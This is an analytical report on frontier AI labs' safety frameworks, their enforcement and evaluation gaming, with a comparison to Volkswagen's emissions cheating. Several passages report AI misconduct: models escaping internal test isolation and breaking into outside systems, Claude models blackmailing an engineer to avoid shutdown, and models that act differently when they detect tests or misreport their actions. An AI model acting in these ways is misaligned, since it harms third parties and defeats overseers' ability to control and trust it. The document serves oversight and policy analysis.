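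Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments. If the scores are low, the group may conclude that the model needs no further safeguards. If they are high, it weighs all the evidence and may ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. A second report describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

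A low score can therefore end the inquiry, but a high score only leads to human review. The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The framework usually doesn't cover minor updates, unless they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

The framework also explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions for doing so are met. It must first confirm what the rival has done and determine that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

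Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) similarly uses "early warning" tests to show whether a model may be approaching a level at which it could cause severe harm without further protection. If the model reaches that level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. General release has to wait until a corporate governance body accepts the argument. In an earlier version, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

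| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of tests | Evidence for the Risk Report | Set scores trigger closer review | Set scores trigger closer review |
| Written judgement | Risk Report on all released models | One report on capability, one on safeguards | Safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
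| Room for exceptions | Company may deviate and report it later | Company may lower safeguards if a rival has weaker ones | Adoption may depend on other developers |

### Changing a rule before it applies

The findings about engineers apply only partly to release decisions, because executives make most of them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An executive who finds a rule inconvenient can try to change it openly instead of evading it. If the board approves the change, the company will have no violation on its record.

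Earlier findings apply better to the staff who run the tests. Anthropic first required a full round of testing every three months, but found that this led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, as the compliance budget would predict.

Anthropic made the largest change to its safety policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which it does not promise to follow alone.

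Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have the risk under control, and its own protections do not yet match theirs. It says it may also pause in other circumstances but does not promise to.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic may be right about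 the competition, but the new policy no longer promises a pause when reckless rivals are close behind, which is when a pause would hurt the company most.

Other changes were smaller but came shortly before the rule would apply. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic justified the change by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users who tricked a public version into helping them.

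In April 2025, OpenAI relaxed its rule against releasing models that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old limit also applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds, but it replaced a fixed limit with a judgement about whether OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient.

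In July 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of a model that can automate AI research. A model no longer meets the definition if overall AI progress stays at a steady pace, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and the new wording may do that better. The revision may also delay outside review, because Anthropic has to commission one only when it heavily redacts a report on a model that has crossed this threshold, unless the Trust asks for one sooner. In February, Anthropic (2026) had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

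None of these changes broke a rule, and both companies published them. But they make a good compliance record less informative, because a company that revises a rule the week before it applies can truthfully say it has never broken the rule.

### Documented shortfalls

The earliest known case involved a safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly to approve major releases. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The work never reached the reviewers, though it is unclear why Microsoft skipped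 the review.

In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. Employees said the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Anthropic reported its own early lapses. When it reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found four:

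- It completed one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing a model's autonomy, without changing the policy first.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one field could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. This margin was supposed to ensure that Anthropic would notice a dangerous ability well before a model acquired it.

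Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That seems reasonable for a three-day delay. The weak techniques are more worrying, because they can make a dangerous model look safe, and a manager reading only the score would not notice. The company began tracking these gaps. It also extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the requirement for a precise margin. These changes may have been sensible corrections to impractical rules, but they also mean that two of the lapses would now be allowed.

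Google and OpenAI have released some models before publishing safety reports, or without publishing any. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Google called the release experimental and published a short report about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies had announced that they would publish such information about important models, so whether they broke a promise depends on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model, which the companies decided themselves.

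### Allegations and replies

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, before the company uses such models internally at large scale. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

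Both sides can cite the text. The list of required safeguards contains no such condition, but the description of the risk beside it mentions long periods of independent action. Because the policy was written rather than automated, OpenAI could settle its meaning after the release. With an automated check, it would have had to do so beforehand.

Other allegations concern the time and staff given to safety work. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's work on severe risks, said automation had allowed "a good balance". Software can run thousands of questions overnight, so faster testing isn't necessarily worse, but it leaves less time for studies that depend on human experts.

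In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Several safety staff have criticised OpenAI on leaving. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling future AI systems, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that by early October 2026 David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

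Robinson's view deserves weight because he was well placed to see how the company turned test results into published conclusions. But a complaint about culture doesn't identify a rule that anyone broke, and people who resign in protest are more likely to be critical than those who stay.

### Releases and training that companies stopped

Labs sometimes halt releases. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns about whether it stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He added that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process". Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, said the published information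 did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

The halt is good evidence that a failed test can stop a release at OpenAI. It can't show how often executives approve a model despite poor results, because outsiders rarely hear of those cases. As with change advisory boards, an investigator would need the test results for the models the company did release.

OpenAI has also interrupted training. In July 2026 it disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, reported early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its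 largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and began preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. It paused training again in September after another escape.

Under the strictest rule in OpenAI's framework, the company must "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold, and described stronger safeguards for its release.

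The rule lets work resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, so this is not a documented breach. But OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but was still rewriting it in August, after the first evidence about Astra had appeared. OpenAI had to work out a limit while a particular product was waiting, as NASA did on the night before the Challenger launch.

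In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

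The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that nobody can yet check, but the delay would probably postpone capabilities by less than six weeks because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic chose these measures itself, so they are evidence of its executives' willingness to slow down rather than of their compliance with a rule.

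### Models that never leave the company

A gate before public release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full ability. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

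Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the tests that labs publish before a release may not represent how the labs use the models internally.

Turning off a model's safeguards for testing can be reasonable, because testers learn little about what a criminal could do with a model if it refuses every dangerous request. The German machine operators who opened a guard to set up a machine also had a reason. In both cases, the people who removed one protection needed another in its place, and the isolated test environment that OpenAI relied on failed.

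The policies cover some internal use. The Preparedness Framework applies to AI agents used only inside the company if they represent a substantial advance, and Google DeepMind extended its reviews in 2025 to some large-scale internal uses. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so staff may already have been using the model for some time.

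Since the escapes, OpenAI has moved more of its controls to an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says companies should have to document safety before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

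These are automated checks of the kind that worked well elsewhere, because software can detect whether a connection exists without anyone having to judge whether it is acceptable. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% additional computing. A research team short of computing power would have a reason to ask for an exemption, so who can grant one matters as much as how well the monitor works.

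### Reviewers from outside

The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed part of an Anthropic Risk Report in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

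METR therefore agreed with the conclusion but did not find that the process behind it was reliable. METR's reassurance will also weaken as the models improve. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public report would probably have been too optimistic, much as the FAA was about MCAS.

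Both companies have since let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

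Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these arrangements. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and see the models' unedited reasoning. They can also examine some of OpenAI's private tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

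| Question | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the staff? | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve them |
| Who decides on further access? | OpenAI, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Who controls the report? | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Can it publish results on internal models? | No |
| Who sees the full version? | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

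Sending the full findings to the board committee addresses the failure that kept senior NASA officials from hearing about the O-rings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the recent escapes happened during internal testing. If Transluce found a problem in an internal model, the public would have to rely on OpenAI's board to act on it.

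None of these terms lets an evaluator stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, such as requiring companies to fix the faults testers find. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require frontier labs to have embedded evaluators.

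### What the law can enforce

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, avoid misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and protect employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

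The law holds a company to what it wrote and does not set a danger level at which the company must stop. A precise promise therefore creates more legal risk than a vague one, which gives a company that wants to keep its freedom a reason to publish general language. A company that later regrets a promise can amend it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

Whether breaching a safety policy is illegal also depends on which document the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is, by its own description, the company's framework under the Californian law. It says that OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the instruction to halt development of a Critical model appears in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as sometimes going beyond legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers internal use only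 "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. Anthropic likewise calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the Californian law in separate documents. A breach of either company's best-known policy would therefore not necessarily break the law, although a false public statement about it might.

European rules have more force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets out one way to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company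 with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

A company can still meet many of these duties by deciding for itself what risk is acceptable, as long as it documents its reasoning. The Commission can challenge that decision, but often only after the release and with less information than the company has.

The California and EU laws bind companies, so an engineer who skips a required test or a chief executive who overrules the safety group exposes the company to a penalty. Under the FTC settlement, Zuckerberg must personally certify Meta's compliance, but neither California nor the EU requires this of the executive who approves a new AI model.

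## Gaming the test, from Volkswagen's diesel engines to AI evaluations

The executives who approve AI models rely on test results, and a company eager to release a model has a stake in those results. Car makers had a similar stake in emissions tests. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that made them run much cleaner in the laboratory than on the road.

### How Volkswagen passed the laboratory test

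A manufacturer cannot sell a new car model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it submits the results of a standard laboratory test. The car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill, and follows a drive cycle, a published schedule of speeds. Instruments measure the pollutants in the exhaust, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. The manufacturer must also describe any feature that changes how the emission controls work. The EPA refuses to certify a car with a "defeat device", a feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without a good reason.

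According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the fraud began in 2006, when the company was designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits. Supervisors realised that they could not design an engine that would both meet the NOx limit and attract enough buyers. Engineers working for them then wrote software that recognised the published drive cycles used in emissions tests. The car ran its emission controls fully during a test but much less effectively on the road, where it sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of NOx. In the larger engines, the software also reduced the use of AdBlue, a urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust, so the cars could have a smaller AdBlue tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services.

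Some engineers objected. In November 2006, employees explained the software to a supervisor, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document they had used in the explanation. The engineers then improved the software's ability to recognise a test by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody steers a car during a test on rollers. Employees raised concerns again, and a supervisor approved the new function in April 2013.

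Managers therefore knew about the gaming and authorised it, which makes Volkswagen an example of a company gaming a regulator's test rather than of engineers gaming their employer's.

### What happened on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. A state laboratory also tested two of them on rollers. The report did not name the cars, but West Virginia University (2019) later identified them.

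| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on a hilly route (about 10 times) | Not tested |

A car can emit more NOx on the road than in the laboratory without any cheating, because real journeys include hills and hard acceleration. Dan Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a difference of three to four times would not be surprising. The Jetta's was far larger. Cold engines emit more NOx, but that could not explain the gap because the engines were already warm when the road tests began. The Passat averaged about six times the limit on a journey of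 nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It met the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed, so its equipment could evidently control NOx outside the laboratory.

Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Californian and federal regulators ran further tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than eighteen months, its employees blamed innocent technical faults, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015. Volkswagen agreed to pay the $4.3 billion in penalties on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion.

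### Europe's road test

Other companies' diesels also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. In Europe, diesel cars that met the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre emitted 700 to 800 on average in real driving, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*. The ICCT reviewed tests of European diesels that authorities had approved before road testing began, and found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77–100% of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading makes a defeat device likely but does not prove there is one.

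Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a more realistic laboratory test. The Commission had been working on the road test since 2007, before the scandal, but the European Court of Auditors concluded that the scandal sped up many changes to the system. The Commission gained powers to test cars, withdraw approvals and impose penalties, and EU countries must now check cars already in use.

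At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) justifies this allowance on the grounds that the measurements were uncertain and manufacturers needed time to adapt. The EU later cut the multiple to 1.43 and, in September 2023, to 1.1. For a diesel car, the permitted amount fell from 168 to 114 and then to 88 milligrams per kilometre.

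The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road measurements of 117 cars by the Commission's own scientists. About 90 of the cars had to pass the road test to be approved, and all of those met their road limits. Many of the older diesels emitted far more than their laboratory limits. The Joint Research Centre attributes the improvement to the road test, though the fines and publicity probably also made manufacturers more careful. The measurements cover only the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the regulation specifies, so a car might still emit more outside those conditions.

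### When a predictable test invites gaming

A fixed, predictable test encourages gaming when failing it has serious consequences. Volkswagen's supervisors knew which drive cycles the regulators would use, and a failed test would have kept the cars off the American market. They also had little reason to expect to be caught, because the United States had no standard for testing cars like these on the road.

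A predictable test is most vulnerable to gaming when honest compliance is difficult or expensive and the product can behave differently during the test without anyone noticing. BMW faced the same published test as Volkswagen, but its X5 mostly met the limit on the road, so predictability alone does not lead to cheating. Google's engineers know exactly what a compiler check looks for, but they rarely try to trick it because fixing the code is usually easier. Europe's road test also has published limits and conditions, but it is harder to game because it resembles ordinary driving. Software that cleaned the exhaust only under test conditions would also have to clean it on many other journeys.

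The broader problem is Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. A laboratory test on rollers no longer predicts much about emissions on the road once engineers design the emissions controls for the rollers alone. The law can apply without dishonesty, because if a company keeps whichever version of a product scores best, some of that version's advantage will be luck.

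### Why an AI team might want a low score

AI companies run danger tests, which measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and safeguard tests, which measure whether it refuses such requests or behaves well under temptation. A team passes a danger test with a low score and a safeguard test with a high one. A team under pressure to release a model therefore has an incentive to test its dangerous abilities half-heartedly and to train it specifically to pass the safeguard test.

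A model's score on a danger test depends heavily on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. They can let the model reason step by step, give it software tools, train it further on the task, and allow it many attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in ten attempts, a tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, even though a criminal could keep trying.

Weak testing has been documented. In its 2024 review, for example, Anthropic admitted gaps in its testing technique. But the admission does not show that anyone wanted a low score, since a busy team could easily have left out the missing steps for lack of time. Reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews raise a similar suspicion, though the company credited automation for the speed. The evidence against Volkswagen is much stronger and includes an engineer's email warning that a test-detecting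 function was "pure" cheating.

Deliberate under-testing would also be harder to prove than Volkswagen's cheating, because investigators could examine the software in the cars, while a half-hearted test leaves only a low score. Companies could make under-testing easier to detect by publishing how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how long the experts spent on it. Outsiders could also compare danger scores with the results companies advertise. For example, a model that sets records in programming but seems unable to find simple security flaws should be tested again.

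### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

The evidence that companies work towards high scores is stronger, although much of it concerns popularity rather than safety. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. Each model's score depends on its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

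*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests. It found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested ten between January and March of that year, while academic labs tested none.

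A company can gain from extra attempts even if all its versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck can easily explain the difference. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

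The advantage grows with the number of attempts. If those margins of error are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true level on average. Companies' private versions usually differ from one another, so choosing the best one may bring a real improvement as well as a lucky score. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Their experiments on the real leaderboard are better evidence.

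The study has other limits. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. The companies did not break the leaderboard's rules, since the organisers allowed private testing, and developers have good reasons to compare several versions before a release. Companies may choose among safeguard results in the same way, but this is only a suspicion.

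The leaderboard also gave some companies material to train on. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all the data from the contests, including users' questions. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such data by training a model on different mixtures. As the share of leaderboard data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training helped only to a limited extent on other tasks.

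### Training on cases like the test

A safeguard test at Anthropic produced a similar result. The company had tested models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting this behavior.

They began by training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas that resembled the test. Examples in which a model behaved well reduced Claude's rate of misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered other situations, so the test results alone would have made the problem look almost solved.

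The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user, not the model, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. This matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the audits. Improving a test score is therefore not a mistake in itself, but the researchers needed the audits to see which method had improved the model's behaviour more widely, because the two scores were nearly the same.

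Anthropic had used the first method on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Those models may have differed from it in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

In this documented case, the researchers trained towards a safety test to correct a fault, not to cheat, and they published the weakness of their first method. The training still harmed the test. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it reduces "our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much safer in general.

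Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. If a model behaved better when it detected a test, its test results would be misleading, as Volkswagen's were, even if no engineer had intended that.

### Running the test until it passes

A team can improve its result without changing the model at all, by repeating a safeguard test and reporting only the best run. Suppose an unsafe model's answers vary, so that it passes one run in ten. The probability that it fails a run is 0.9, and the probability that it fails ten independent runs is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The probability of at least one pass is therefore:

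1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

| Independent runs | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

A test that catches 90% of the models that should fail will catch only 35% of them if the team can run it ten times and needs only one pass. The drop is smaller if the runs are not independent. For example, a model that fails because of one consistent habit will probably fail every time.

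The company should remove the gain by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them. The unsafe model will then pass about 10% of the runs on average, and extra runs will only make its true pass rate clearer. The company must also decide beforehand how many passes are enough. If it requires at least eight out of ten, the unsafe model has about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of getting through, while a safe model that passes 95% of its runs would get through about 99% of the time.

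Reporting every run is not enough if the team can choose when to stop. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 10%, and the team repeats the test until the first pass, then publishes the whole record. It would report a perfect result if the first run passed, and one out of fifteen if the first pass came on the fifteenth run. Over many such trials, the reported pass rate would average about 26%.

The rule should still allow a team to correct a fault and test again, as programmers do. The published record should then include the earlier failure, and the new runs should use fresh questions in case the fix works only on the old ones. Software can count official runs, but it cannot stop a team from practising on a private copy of the test, and a coding agent might alter the test itself.

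For a danger test, the company should fix a minimum number of attempts instead, and count any success as a warning.

### Hidden tests and outside testers

One defence against training towards a test is to hide some of the questions from the people who train the model. The audits that Kutasov and colleagues used served this purpose, because the model had trained on cases resembling the main test but not the audits. A separate team inside the company can run hidden tests fairly cheaply.

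Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from judging their quality. Hidden questions also become less useful with repeated use, because a team that changes a model after each result gradually learns which changes raise the score, so someone has to keep writing new questions. A hidden test may still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes automated audits as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

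Engineers may also think it unfair to fail a test whose contents they did not know. Europe's road test offers a compromise. Manufacturers know the emissions limit and the range of driving conditions, but traffic and weather make every drive different. An AI company could publish the behaviour it requires and the kinds of situation it will test, and hide only the individual cases.

Outside testers are useful because they do not need the product to pass. The West Virginia study also cost very little compared with the penalties that followed. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. The low budget may be one reason the team tested only three cars. But outsiders can have their own interests, as Cohere's researchers did when they studied a leaderboard on which their company competes.

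AI evaluators depend more on the company's cooperation than the regulators who investigated Volkswagen did. Volkswagen's cars were on public sale, so anyone who could measure their exhaust could find the gap between test and road emissions. Outsiders can similarly test a public AI model, but only the company can give them access to an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards. Even once they knew of the gap, the regulators needed more than a year to establish its cause, because Volkswagen controlled the software and gave misleading answers. Access to internal records would have shortened the investigation. Giving outsiders access to an unprotected AI model, however, carries a security risk, because each additional user is another person from whom someone could steal it.

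### Margins and checks after release

A safety margin allows for tests that underestimate a model. Suppose a company believes a model would be dangerous if it could solve half of a set of weapons-related tasks. The company could require stronger safeguards once a model scores 25%, which would protect the public even if the testers drew out only half of the model's ability. But it would also restrict some harmless models, such as one that scored 30% after thorough testing and could do no better. Margins are also hard to set, so Anthropic's policy no longer requires a precise one.

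No reasonable safety margin would have stopped Volkswagen. Both Volkswagens tested would have passed in the laboratory even if the limit had been a third lower, yet one emitted up to 35 times the limit on the road. A margin can make up for moderate errors, but not for a product that behaves quite differently outside the test. The allowance in Europe's road test works in the opposite direction, giving manufacturers the benefit of measurement error. An AI company would do the same if it dismissed a slightly worrying danger score as noise.

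Checks after release can find problems that earlier tests missed, because they measure the product in use. Under its settlement, Volkswagen had to test cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* notes that the agency added screening for defeat devices to its checks within days of accusing the company. The EU's latest standard, Euro 7, began to apply to new types of car on 29 November 2026. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reports that it focuses on brakes, tyres and batteries. It also gives drivers up-to-date information about their own car's pollutant emissions from its on-board systems, according to the European Parliament. A manufacturer would find it harder to hide a gap between emissions in tests and on the road if every car measured its own exhaust.

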